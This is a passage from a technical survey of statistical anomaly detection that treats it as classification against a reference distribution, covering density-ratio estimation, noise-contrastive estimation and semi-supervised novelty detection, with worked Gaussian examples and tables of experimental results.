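Levels above 1 are seldom useful because they flag places where the data are denser than the reference, which contradicts the idea that anomalies are not concentrated.

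### Artificial negatives

Before 2005, researchers had already tried generating artificial anomalies for problems such as network intrusion, labeling them as negatives and training a classifier. The equivalence justifies this heuristic, provided that the negatives are drawn from μ and the two classes have total weights s and 1−s, whatever the sample sizes. With n data points and n′ reference points, each data point gets the weight 1/((1+ρ)n) and each reference point gets ρ/((1+ρ)n′).

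The weights are easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer trains on 1,000 normal inputs and 2,000 uniform samples and gives all 3,000 the same weight. Normal inputs then make up a share s = 1/3 of the training set, so ρ = 2. In the Gaussian example, this puts the boundary at |x| = 1.18, and the detector flags 24% of normal inputs. Steinwart and colleagues warn that other ways of sampling the negatives may lead to bad performance.

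### A risk that can be measured without anomalies

The standard way to judge an estimated level set was the μ-volume of the region where it disagrees with the true one. Nobody can compute this volume in practice, because the true set is unknown. Steinwart and colleagues also strongly believed that no method could estimate it from test data with guaranteed accuracy. Their replacement is the error rate on the artificial classification problem:

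risk = (A + ρV) / (1 + ρ),

where A is the fraction of normal inputs that the detector flags and V is the fraction of the reference distribution that it accepts. Held-out normal data give an estimate of A, and fresh draws from μ give an estimate of V, so the test needs no real anomalies.

At ρ = 0.25 in the Gaussian example, the cut-off 2.35 has a risk of 10.9%. Cutting at 1.96 raises the risk to 11.8%, because the detector flags more normal inputs, and cutting at 3 raises it to 12.2%, because the detector accepts more of the reference. Theorem 4 of the paper covers the general case. If h equals ρ only on a set with no volume, the risk of a sequence of detectors approaches the lowest possible value if and only if the volume of disagreement approaches zero.

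The disagreement shrinks faster when less of the reference distribution has h close to ρ. In the Gaussian example, h crosses ρ with a nonzero slope, so the disagreement is at most a constant times the square root of the excess risk. Cutting the excess risk to a quarter halves this bound.

Some statisticians had searched for level sets by maximizing the "excess mass", the share of data in a region minus ρ times the region's share of μ. This quantity equals 1 − (1+ρ) × risk, so they had been minimizing a classification error without noticing it. They had not used the quantity to compare finished detectors.

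### The support vector machine and its rival

Steinwart and colleagues then built a detector on the standard classifier of the time, the support vector machine (SVM). It learns a function f that is positive on inputs it accepts. With the Gaussian kernel they used, f is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on training points, plus a constant. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the label, and a penalty that keeps f smooth. Minimizing the hinge loss recovers only which side of the boundary x falls on, while minimizing the logistic loss, covered in the next section, also recovers the class probability and therefore the density ratio.

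They proved that the SVM is consistent, meaning that its risk converges to the lowest possible value, whatever the distributions, as the number of data points and reference samples grows and the penalty shrinks slowly enough. This result does not give a rate of convergence. *Density Level Detection is Classification*, a shorter version of the work, gives learning rates, but only under extra assumptions about how h behaves near the level.

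The main competing method was the one-class SVM. *Support vector method for novelty detection* (2000) describes its aim as finding a simple region that a new normal input falls outside with a probability fixed in advance. The one-class SVM trains on normal data alone and uses no reference distribution. Steinwart and colleagues also fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians by maximum likelihood. They chose the settings for all four methods by minimizing the risk on validation data.

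Two of the three experiments used synthetic data with ten dimensions. In one, each coordinate was an average of two to five uniform random numbers, which makes the data roughly Gaussian. In the other, half of the points were shifted by one unit along the last axis, which gives two clusters. The methods trained on 1,000 normal points and 2,000 uniform reference points, and were tested on 100,000 of each. The third experiment used outgoing network traffic from one computer over 16 months, summarized as twelve features per hour (such as the number of sessions and the bytes per packet). This gave 11,664 points, of which 4,000 were used for training. The reference distribution μ was uniform on the twelve-dimensional unit cube.

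On the synthetic data, the Gaussian models did best, as expected for nearly Gaussian data, and the new SVM came next at most levels. The one-class SVM was clearly worse than the others at low ρ, the useful range. The gap was wider with two clusters, and wider still with fewer training points. On the network traffic, the new SVM and the Gaussian mixture had nearly identical risks at all levels but one, and both were much better than the one-class SVM and the single Gaussian at nearly every level.

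The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the risk measures how well a detector separates the data from μ, and the one-class SVM never trains on samples from μ. Steinwart and colleagues said that this might penalize the one-class SVM, but that they knew of no fairer way to include it. The traffic experiment also contained no labeled attacks, so it shows only that the SVM can separate real traffic from uniform noise, and an intruder's traffic may look nothing like uniform noise.

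### The reference is a model of the anomalies

The user still needs to know something about the outliers, and expresses that knowledge by choosing μ and ρ. Steinwart and colleagues accept this and distinguish two situations. If the choice of μ and ρ defines what an anomaly is, that choice cannot be wrong. But if the inputs have true labels that nobody has recorded, such as "intrusion" and "normal use", μ and ρ are guesses about those labels, and a detector whose risk is close to the lowest possible can still be poor at finding intrusions.

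Steinwart and colleagues also give the right choice for the second situation, where the samples come from the mixture m of normal inputs and outliers. The reference should be the outlier density q, and the level should be 2π, twice the share of outliers. An input then falls at or below the level, m(x)/q(x) ≤ 2π, exactly when πq(x)/m(x) ≥ 1/2, which means it is at least as likely to be an outlier as not. But the designer doesn't know q and has to guess a reference. Steinwart and colleagues therefore objected to judging anomaly detectors by their error on labeled classification data, because that error depends on the quality of the guess as well as the quality of the algorithm. The benchmarks in the first section judge detectors this way.

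A designer who has examples of some anomalies can put them in the reference. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, warn against using only those. Suppose the known sick patients all have high blood pressure. A classifier trained on them and on healthy patients will classify a very low reading as normal, because low readings are even rarer among the known sick than among the healthy. They instead mix the known anomalies with uniform samples.

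In the shifted example, with N(2,1) alone as the reference, the best detector is the one-sided test from the previous section, which accepts x = −4. With a reference that is half N(2,1) and half uniform from −5 to 5, the best detector at the same 5% false alarm rate flags x above 1.72 or below −2.47. It detects 61.2% of the known outliers, down from 63.9%, and 32% of outliers from N(−2,1), up from about one in 8,000. Lau and colleagues trained neural networks with this kind of mixed reference and reported improvements on five real datasets. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) also applies the 2005 result to neural networks, but with only synthetic anomalies.

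A uniform reference becomes hard to use as the number of dimensions grows. With ten independent N(0,1) coordinates and a reference that is uniform from −5 to 5 in each, the box in which every coordinate lies within 1.96 of zero contains 60% of the normal inputs but only 0.0086% of the reference. On average, 0.17 of 2,000 reference samples would land in that box. The classifier then has almost no negatives near the data, and many different boundaries separate the two classes equally well. The consistency theorem still holds, but the number of samples needed to determine the boundary grows very quickly. For an image of 3,072 numbers, no feasible number of uniform samples would be enough, so the reference has to lie closer to the data.

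## 2008 to 2012: classifiers that learn the ratio from samples

A support vector machine finds the boundary of one level set of the density ratio, so each additional level requires training another machine. Logistic regression uses the same two sets of samples to learn the ratio at every level in a single training run.

### The minimizer of the logistic loss

Suppose the designer has n_p normal inputs and n_q outliers, real or artificial. A classifier gives each input x a number f(x), the log-odds that x is an outlier. The probability it assigns to "outlier" is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The logistic loss for each sample is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, which is log(1 + e^(−f)) for an outlier and log(1 + e^f) for a normal input.

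Per unit of width, a narrow strip around x contains about n_q q(x) outliers and n_p p(x) normal inputs, so the strip adds this much to the total loss:

L(f) = n_q q(x) log(1 + e^(−f)) + n_p p(x) log(1 + e^f).

If the classifier can choose f separately at each x, the total is smallest when every strip's share is smallest. The derivative of L with respect to f is

(n_p p(x) e^f − n_q q(x)) / (1 + e^f),

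which is zero when e^f = n_q q(x) / (n_p p(x)). The second derivative is positive, so this is the only minimum. Taking logarithms gives

f\*(x) = log r(x) + log(n_q/n_p).

The classifier has seen only samples, and its best possible output is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant.

In the shifted example, where p = N(0,1) and q = N(2,1), drawing 1,000 samples from each distribution puts about 5.4 normal inputs and 39.9 outliers in a strip of width 0.1 around x = 2. The best outlier probability a classifier can assign to the strip is the proportion of outliers in it, 0.88. The log-odds are log(39.9/5.4) = 2, which matches the formula log r = 2x − 2 at x = 2.

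With 9,000 normal inputs instead of 1,000, the strip contains nine times as many of them, and the log-odds there fall by 2.2 to −0.2. They fall by the same amount everywhere else, so the inputs keep their order. The classifier now switches from "normal" to "outlier" at x = 2.10 instead of x = 1. This doesn't affect a designer who sets the threshold from held-out normal inputs, because the cut-off in x for any given false alarm rate is the same with either training set. The support vector machine was much more sensitive to the balance, because there the weights decided which level set it would find.

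All this assumes that f can take any shape. Suppose we fit a straight line f(x) = a + bx to the nested example, where q = N(0, 0.5²). Both distributions are symmetric about zero, so the best slope is b = 0 and every input gets the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The true log-ratio is log 2 − 1.5x². Adding an x² term lets the classifier match this curve and raises the AUROC to 0.705, the best possible. When the model cannot express log r, the class balance can also affect the ranking, because it changes which errors add most to the loss.

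### Which losses recover the ratio

The logistic loss is one of many that work. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is smallest only when the classifier outputs the true class probability. Some losses apply to a score instead, and an invertible function converts the best score into that probability. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, showed that essentially any loss of either kind can be used to estimate a density ratio.

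The exponential loss, used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is e^(−f) for an outlier and e^f for a normal input. With equal class sizes, the same calculation as before gives a best score of ½ log r. The square loss, (1 − f)² for outliers and (1 + f)² for normal inputs, gives (r − 1)/(r + 1). Both scores increase with r, so either one ranks inputs in the same order as r and can be converted back to r.

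The hinge loss of the support vector machine charges max(0, 1 − f) for an outlier and max(0, 1 + f) for a normal input. Between −1 and 1, the expected loss per unit of width is proportional to

q(x)(1 − f) + p(x)(1 + f) = q(x) + p(x) + f (p(x) − q(x)),

which is a straight line in f. The minimum is therefore at f = 1 where q is larger and at f = −1 where p is larger. The best scores for the shifted example are:

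| x | Ratio r | Logistic | Exponential | Square | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | −2 | −1 | −0.76 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 1 |

The hinge column distinguishes only inputs with r above 1 from inputs with r below 1. As a detection score, it has an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.921 for the others. A real support vector machine outputs intermediate values because its penalty keeps f smooth, but those values need not rank inputs by r. The benefit is that the trained machine often depends on only some of the training points. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, found that this sparseness does not occur when the class probabilities can be estimated unambiguously.

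In practice the loss never quite reaches its minimum, and a small error in a probability can be a large error in a ratio. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, for example, correspond to ratios of 99 and 999. Menon and Ong showed that the loss still limits the error in the ratio. For equal class sizes, the excess of the loss over its minimum equals half the average, over normal inputs, of a Bregman divergence between the true and the estimated ratio. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between two numbers, and the squared difference is one example. They also noted that ordering the inputs does not require this result. Detection uses only the ordering, so it is easier than applications that need the value of r, such as reweighting a training set to match new conditions.

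### Noise-contrastive estimation

The same classifier can also recover p. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed this as a way to fit density models that can't be normalized in practice. It is easy to write a function that is large for typical images and small for others, but turning it into a density requires dividing it by its integral Z over all possible images, and most useful functions have no formula for Z.

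Fitting by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible under the model, needs Z. If log(1/Z) were a free parameter c, the fit could make the data look as probable as it liked by raising c forever. Gutmann and Hyvärinen instead trained a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise with a known density p_n. In the direction that favours data, they wrote the log-odds for equal sample sizes as

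log-odds = log p_model(x) + c − log p_n(x).

Here log p_model is the unnormalized model. Raising the constant c makes the classifier more confident that data samples are data, but it also makes noise samples look like data, which the loss penalizes. Training therefore brings c to the right value along with the other parameters.

If p = N(0,1) again and the noise comes from N(0, 2²), the best log-odds in favour of data are 0.693 − 0.375x². Adding the known log-density of the noise, −1.612 − 0.125x², gives −0.919 − 0.5x², which is the log-density of N(0,1). The classifier therefore gives the height of the bell curve at zero, e^(−0.919) = 0.399, without computing an integral.

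*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that, with unlimited data and a model of any shape, the objective has a single maximum, at the true log-density, provided that the noise has positive density wherever the data do. Where there is no noise, the classifier learns nothing about p. If the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model is already normalized, the variance of the estimates is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. Gutmann and Hyvärinen advised using as much noise as the computer can handle and choosing noise that resembles the data, for example in its covariance. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the classifier can tell them apart too easily and need not learn much about the structure of the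 data.

An ordinary discriminator, like the one in the derivation above, does not have this structure, so its f can be any function the network can express. It gives the ratio without requiring either density, so the outliers can be photographs from a collection whose density is unknown. However, the designer cannot recover p from it.

A detector may not need the data density p itself. Suppose the noise in noise-contrastive estimation and the outliers both follow N(2,1). The classifier's log-odds then give the ratio test. If the designer adds back the log of the noise density to get log p and flags low values, the detector uses only the distance score and discards what the classifier had learned about the outliers.

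### Fitting the ratio itself

A third approach skips the class probabilities. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, fitted a function s(x) to the ratio by least squares. The squared error, averaged over normal inputs, is

½ ∫ (s − r)² p dx = ½ ∫ s² p dx − ∫ s q dx + constant,

because r p = q. The first integral is an average over normal inputs and the second an average over outliers, so samples are enough to estimate both, and the unknown r has disappeared.

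When s is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the minimum comes from solving a set of linear equations. For s(x) = a + bx in the shifted example, the objective is ½(a² + b²) − (a + 2b), which is smallest at a = 1 and b = 2. The line 1 + 2x approximates e^(2x−2) poorly and is negative for x below −0.5, but it ranks the inputs correctly. Kanamori and colleagues used up to 100 bell-shaped bumps instead of a line. They solved the equations with a penalty on large weights, then set any negative weight to zero. The formula also gives the cross-validation error directly, so choosing the width of the bumps takes little compute.

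An earlier method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), maximizes the average of log s over samples from the numerator and requires s to average 1 over samples from the denominator. Menon and Ong showed that KLIEP and least squares both minimize proper losses for which the ratio itself is the best score, so direct fitting is also a form of classification. An error near a ratio of 100 counts 1/5,050 as much as an error of the same size near a ratio of 1 under the logistic loss, 1/100 as much under KLIEP, and equally under least squares. A detector that must raise few false alarms needs a high threshold on the ratio, which is 65 for a false alarm rate of 0.1% in the shifted example. Menon and Ong suggested least-squares fitting for ranking problems where accuracy at the top of the list matters most.

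The older method estimated each density separately, by placing a small bump on every sample, and then divided the estimates. Kanamori and colleagues compared it with direct estimation of the ratio on Gaussian distributions in 1 to 20 dimensions, where the true ratio was known. With 100 samples from the denominator distribution, the older method's error rose sharply with the dimension, while the errors of logistic regression, KLIEP and least squares stayed much smaller.

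Their outlier experiment used a clean set of normal inputs and a second set with a few outliers mixed in. They estimated the density of the clean set divided by that of the mixed set, so that outliers get low values. This ratio has the mixture m in its denominator, and the next section explains why it gives the same ranking as r. On twelve small datasets, the mean AUROCs were:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Computing time relative to least squares |
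|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.685 | 11.7 |
| Least squares | 0.661 | 1.0 |
| Bump density of the clean data | 0.623 | 8.7 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.596 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.530 | 5.4 |

These are weak detectors. Logistic regression was the best method on a heart-disease dataset (0.833) and much worse than guessing on another (0.161). In theory it estimates the same ratio as the top two methods, but that guarantee applies to the minimizer of the loss and gives little assurance about a fit to a handful of outliers. The mixed set included only 1% of the available outliers, so it probably differed from the clean set by only a few points, and chance differences between the samples could easily outweigh them.

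### Samples that barely overlap

The derivation of the logistic minimizer used the expected number of samples of each kind in every strip. With finite data, a strip may contain samples of only one kind, or no samples.

If the outliers are moved further away, to N(10,1), the true log-ratio is 10x − 50. In 1,000 samples of each kind, the largest normal input is typically near 3.2 and the smallest outlier near 6.8. Any rising line that crosses zero between these two points classifies every sample correctly, and making it steeper about that crossing point always lowers the loss, so the slope grows without limit instead of settling at 10. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) analyzes the same failure for N(m,1) and N(−m,1), where the true slope is 2m.

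The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average of log r over the outliers, in units called nats, and equals 2 nats in the shifted example and 50 nats for the outliers at 10. In the experiments of *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), estimation by classification typically worked below about 20 nats but often failed badly when the gap was large enough, and the paper calls such a gap a density chasm. For two bell curves of unit width, 20 nats means a distance of 6.3 between their centres. More data helped very little on a one-dimensional toy problem, even though the model had the correct form, with the error falling only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

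When the input is a single number, a wrong slope does not affect detection, because every increasing function gives the same ranking. With more dimensions, the direction is also undetermined. Suppose each input has a second coordinate that follows N(0,1) for both normal inputs and outliers, so the ratio does not depend on it. The function x₁ + ½x₂ still separates the 1,000 samples of each kind with a clear margin, and the training procedure determines which separating function the classifier learns.

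Both scores catch practically all outliers from the training distribution, so a test on those outliers shows no difference. But if the outliers met in use lie around (5, −8) with unit spread, the ratio score flags 99.96% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, and the tilted score flags 23%. The tilted score's failure matters, even though the ranking of the training samples is perfect, because detectors often face outliers that differ from the ones in training.

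The gap between images and noise is usually wide. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that a classifier can tell the two apart with very high accuracy without learning anything meaningful about images. This limits how much it helps to follow the advice to use more noise.

Direct fitting has a similar problem. In the least-squares objective, a flexible network can lower the loss without limit by raising s ever higher at the outlier samples while keeping it small at the normal ones. Kato and Teshima (2021) call this train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. They added a correction to the loss to prevent it and reported favourable results on outlier detection with a clean reference set.

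### Crossing the gap in steps

Telescoping estimation replaces one hard comparison with several easier ones. It places intermediate distributions between p and q, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair and adds up the log-ratios. Between N(0,1) and N(10,1), the intermediate distributions can be centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each of the five pairs is then a copy of the shifted example, 2 nats apart, and the log-ratio between the distributions centred at a and a + 2 is 2x − 2a − 2. The five log-ratios add up to 10x − 50, which is the log-ratio between N(0,1) and N(10,1).

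But each classifier must also score inputs far from its own training samples. The first one, trained on curves centred at 0 and 2, must score an input at 10. A straight-line fit is still correct there, but a neural network's output may not be. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy using Multinomial Logistic* (2023) identifies this mismatch as a cause of large errors. It instead trains one classifier with a class for each distribution, including p and q. The log-ratio of p and q is then the difference between two of its outputs, and every output is trained on samples from all the distributions. *Classification Diffusion Models* attributes telescoping's failure on anything more complicated than handwritten digits to the same mismatch.

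The steps can also become infinitely small. If p_t is a family of densities that moves smoothly from one distribution at t = 0 to the other at t = 1, then

log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(x) dt.

For curves centred at 10t, the rate of change inside the integral is 10x − 100t, which again integrates to 10x − 50. A network learns the rate of change from samples along the path, but scoring a single input takes many evaluations of the network, one for each value of t in the numerical integration.

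*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes the log-ratio with one network evaluation. It writes the rate of change as a sum of terms h_k(x) g_k(t), where the g_k are fixed functions of t with known integrals. The network outputs all the h_k at once, and the log-ratio is their sum weighted by those integrals. The paper uses a few hundred overlapping bump-shaped functions for the g_k. Mutually orthogonal functions that include a constant work poorly because all of them except the constant integrate to zero. A single h_k then has to equal the whole log-ratio, which was the original problem.

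They tested the method on pairs of 160-dimensional Gaussians with an average log-ratio of 40 nats, twice the value at which simple classifiers start to fail. The mean squared error was 0.47 with one shape of bump and 456 with another, so accuracy depends heavily on a setting that the designer has to choose. The theory also assumes that every density on the path stays above a positive constant throughout a bounded region, which excludes cases with no overlap.

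For detection, Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the normal images and 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, as the reference. They trained the network on raw pixels, without the class labels. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.86 on similar images (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and 0.92 on dissimilar ones (handwritten digits and house numbers). Logistic, least-squares-type and other direct estimators of about the same size scored below 0.60. A solver-based method of the same family was nearly as accurate as the new one, but its evaluation took about 285 seconds, compared with 37 for the new method.

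With CIFAR-100 as the normal set, the new method and its closest rival both reached only 0.61 on similar images, and the direct estimators reached about 0.52. The winning-class probability of an ordinary classifier achieved about the same 0.92 on house numbers alone. Low overlap may not explain the direct estimators' poor results, because the CIFAR images originally came from the same web collection as the reference, so the two sets probably overlap a good deal.

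### Where neither distribution has samples

For inputs far from both sets of training samples, the classifier's output depends on the form of the model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained a small network on a million samples to separate N(−0.4, 1) from N(0.4, 1), and it gave confident answers well outside the data. They describe this as overconfident extrapolation, but the confidence is correct in this example, because the true log-ratio is 0.8x and an outlier is about 120 times as likely as a normal input at x = 6. However, the training set almost certainly contained no sample beyond 6, and the network would have been just as confident if the true ratio had begun to fall there.

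Their remedy is a classifier with two outputs, which they treat as amounts of evidence e₁ for "outlier" and e₀ for "normal". The score is (e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + 1), which approximates e₁/e₀ when there is plenty of evidence and equals 1 when there is none. The main term of the training loss is the logistic loss on the probability (e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + e₁ + 2), which by itself would recover the density ratio r. A second term penalizes evidence for the wrong class, so the fitted score need not equal r exactly.

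Hölle and colleagues applied this to street scenes, where the detector must mark the pixels of an unknown object. A large pretrained image network, which they left unchanged, turned each image into feature vectors of 1,024 numbers, and a small classifier scored each vector. They made outliers by pasting objects from a general photo collection into images of city streets. They measured FPR95 on five benchmarks under the Hendrycks definition, as the share of normal pixels flagged.

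The average was 2.50%, against 4.41% for an ordinary logistic classifier with the same architecture and training data. Average precision, a metric similar to AUPR, rose from 87.4% to 90.9%. Results improved on all five benchmarks, most of all on one with real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which differ considerably from the pasted objects. On that benchmark, the share of normal pixels flagged fell from 6.63% to 1.20%.

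The claim that 2.50% is the lowest average among current methods is less well supported, because most competitors report results on only some of the five benchmarks. One competitor averages 3.52% over four benchmarks and has a higher average precision, 94.2%, but it was trained on more street images and a richer set of outliers.

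## 2009 to 2010: learning from unlabeled data with an unknown share of outliers

If some inputs in a system's unlabeled log are outliers, the log contains samples from the true outlier distribution q, so the designer doesn't have to guess a reference distribution. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, showed that a clean sample of normal inputs and an unlabeled log are enough to learn the best detector, even if π, the share of outliers, is unknown. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, extended the theory and tested it on 18 datasets.

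The clean sample comes from p, for example through a controlled experiment, and the log comes from the mixture m = (1−π)p + πq. The outliers need not be rare, and p and q can have any shape.

### The log ranks inputs in the right order

Dividing the mixture density by p gives

m(x)/p(x) = (1−π) + π r(x).

When π is above 0, the right-hand side increases linearly with r, so m/p ranks inputs in the same order as r. The best test of p against m is therefore also the best test of p against q. Its false alarm rate is the same in both problems, because normal inputs follow p in both. Without knowing π, the designer can train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean sample from the log, as if every logged input were an outlier, and use its output as the score. The shared ranking also explains why Kanamori and colleagues could detect outliers by estimating p/m, which falls as r rises.

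The log helps most when the outliers lie where normal inputs are common. In the nested example, where q = N(0, 0.5²), flagging low values of p gave an AUROC of 0.295. If one logged reading in ten is an outlier, then m/p = 0.9 + 0.2 exp(−1.5x²), which peaks at zero. With enough data, the classifier learns to flag readings near zero and reaches the best possible AUROC, 0.705. Readings within 0.063 of zero make up 5.0% of the clean sample and 5.5% of the log. In a log of 10,000 readings, that is 550 instead of the 500 expected without outliers, and chance alone would move the count by about 22.

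The method assumes that the normal inputs in the log follow the same distribution p as the clean sample. Suppose the distribution of normal inputs has drifted slightly, to N(0.1, 1), while the outliers stay the same. The ratio of the log's density to p is then 1.10 at x = 0 and 1.21 at x = 3. The classifier therefore ranks a reading of 3 as more suspicious than a reading of 0, although outliers practically never reach 3, because it learns any difference between the two samples, including differences that outliers don't cause.

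### The proof without densities

Blanchard and colleagues also proved the result for distributions without densities and for any fixed set of detectors, such as all linear rules. Let A be a detector's false alarm rate, M its miss rate (the share of outliers it accepts) and W the share of the log it accepts. The detector accepts 1−A of the normal inputs and M of the outliers, so

W = (1−π)(1−A) + πM.

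Among detectors with the same false alarm rate, the first term is constant, so the detector that accepts the smallest share of the log misses the fewest outliers. The designer can measure W without labels.

Theorem 1 covers the more usual case, where the false alarm rate must be at most α. A detector accepts the smallest share of the log among those in the set that meet this limit if and only if its false alarm rate is exactly α and its miss rate is the lowest among them.

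To prove the "if" direction, take a detector with A = α and the lowest miss rate, and suppose that a rival within the limit accepts less of the log. Solving the formula for M gives

M = (W − (1−π)(1−A)) / π.

The rival has a smaller W and subtracts at least as much, because its A is at most α. Its miss rate would therefore be below the minimum, which is impossible. Conversely, if a detector that accepts the smallest share of the log missed more outliers than necessary or had a false alarm rate below α, its W would be larger than that of the best detector with A = α. This contradicts the assumption that it accepts the smallest share.

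The theorem assumes that for every false alarm rate α, the set contains a detector with exactly that rate and the lowest miss rate. Allowing detectors to flag some inputs at random, as the Neyman–Pearson test does at ties, is essentially enough to guarantee this.

### The price of a small share

A trained detector only comes close to the minimum. Suppose that it accepts a share of the log that is larger than the minimum by e, and that its false alarm rate exceeds α by at most ε. Subtracting the formula for W for the two detectors and dividing by π gives

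excess miss rate ≤ (e + (1−π)ε) / π.

If π = 0.01 and the false alarm rate is exactly right, accepting a share of the log that is 0.001 too large can mean a miss rate that is 0.1 too high.

In the shifted example, where q = N(2,1), the ratio test catches 63.9% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate, and the distance score |x| catches 51.6%. In a log of 10,000 inputs with 100 outliers, the ratio test therefore flags about 12 more inputs on average. But the two detectors disagree on about 500 inputs, most of them normal, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 22. With the same share of outliers, the log must contain about 135,000 inputs for the average difference to reach two standard deviations. When one input in ten is an outlier, about 1,500 are enough.

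The log-ratio loses contrast in the same way. Between x = 0 and x = 2, log r rises by 4, while log(m/p) rises by 0.58 at π = 0.1 and by 0.07 at π = 0.01. A classifier trained on the unlabeled data has to learn the much weaker trend. The contrast is better where r is large. At π = 0.01, the unlabeled data is only 2.6% denser than the clean data at x = 1.645, the cut-off for a false alarm rate of 5%. At x = 3.09, the cut-off for 0.1%, it is 64% denser, but few samples fall there.

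### How much data it takes

Blanchard and colleagues analyzed a procedure that picks, from a set of detectors, the one that accepts the fewest logged inputs while flagging at most about a share α of the clean sample. Their bound depends on the VC dimension V of the set, which is the largest number of points that its detectors can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. With n_p clean inputs and n_m logged ones, their Theorem 2 gives, with probability 1−δ,

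excess miss rate ≤ (c/π) (ε(n_p) + ε(n_m)), where ε(k) = √((V log k − log δ)/k)

and c is a constant that does not depend on the distributions. A similar bound without the factor 1/π covers the false alarm rate.

Both samples must grow, because a huge unlabeled sample does not make up for a small clean one. If we ignore the logarithm, the same guarantee takes 100 times as much data at π = 0.01 as at π = 0.1, close to the factor of about 90 in the shifted example.

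The bound shows that the error shrinks to zero as the samples grow, but it is not very informative at ordinary sample sizes. For rules of the form "flag x above t", which have V = 1, with 10,000 inputs in each sample, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the bound on the excess miss rate is 0.70 at π = 0.1. At π = 0.01 it is 7, which is useless because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

Earlier methods for learning from one labeled class and unlabeled data often needed to know π. Others guessed which unlabeled inputs belonged to the missing class, trained a classifier on the guess and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. Blanchard and colleagues considered these heuristic and sensitive to the initial guess. They also pointed out that unlabeled data help only slightly in ordinary classification, where labeled examples of both classes are available, whereas in outlier detection they let the detector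 adapt to the actual outliers.

### Experiments on eighteen datasets

The datasets were standard classification benchmarks with 2 to 300 features. One class served as the normal inputs and the other as the outliers. Half of the test data formed the log, and the other half served to measure AUROC. The detector estimated the two densities with Gaussian bumps and divided the log's by the clean one. Its competitor used only the clean density and flagged low values. A one-class support vector machine did about as well as this competitor. These are the AUROCs on five of the datasets:

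| Dataset | Features | Low density | Ratio, π = 0.5 | Ratio, π = 0.2 | Ratio, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| Heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| Waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| Splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 |

On the ionosphere and splice data, the low-density detector is worse than guessing, as in the nested example, and the log greatly improves detection even at π = 0.1. The banana outliers lie mostly in the tails of the normal data, so the log adds little. On the heart data, the ratio falls well behind the low-density detector when outliers are scarce. This is expected from the 1/π penalty, since the smallest logs contained fewer than ten outliers at π = 0.1. Blanchard and colleagues found the largest gains on datasets with at least 18 features,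 and suggested that the assumption of uniform outliers gets worse as the dimension grows.

### When the log contains no outliers

If π = 0, the log and the clean sample come from the same distribution, and the classifier has no difference between them to learn. In the experiments its AUROC fell to around one half. A designer often can't rule this case out, although the next section describes a test for it.

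The remedy is to add a small number of artificial uniform samples to the log. If they make up a share ν of the enlarged log and have density u, the ratio becomes

(1−ν)(1−π) + (1−ν)π r(x) + ν u(x)/p(x).

When π = 0, only the last term varies, and the detector flags points where p is low, as Bishop's does. When π is well above ν, the term with r dominates in most places. In the shifted example, with π = 0.1, ν = 0.01 and artificial samples spread evenly from −5 to 5, the best detector at a 5% false alarm rate flags x above 1.65 or below −3.16. It catches 63.6% of the outliers, compared with 63.9% without the artificial samples.

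Theorem 3 of the paper shows the trade-off in choosing ν. If π = 0, the excess miss rate against uniform outliers can be as large as the classifier's error divided by ν, so ν should not be tiny. If π is positive, the bound contains an extra term of about ν/π, so ν should be much smaller than π. Because the designer doesn't know π, the choice of ν has to be a compromise.

Blanchard and colleagues tried three amounts, adding uniform samples equal to 100%, 50% or 10% of the size of the log. They ranked the five methods on each dataset from 1 (best) to 5 and averaged the ranks:

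| Outliers in the log | Low density | Ratio | Hybrid, 100% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 20% | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
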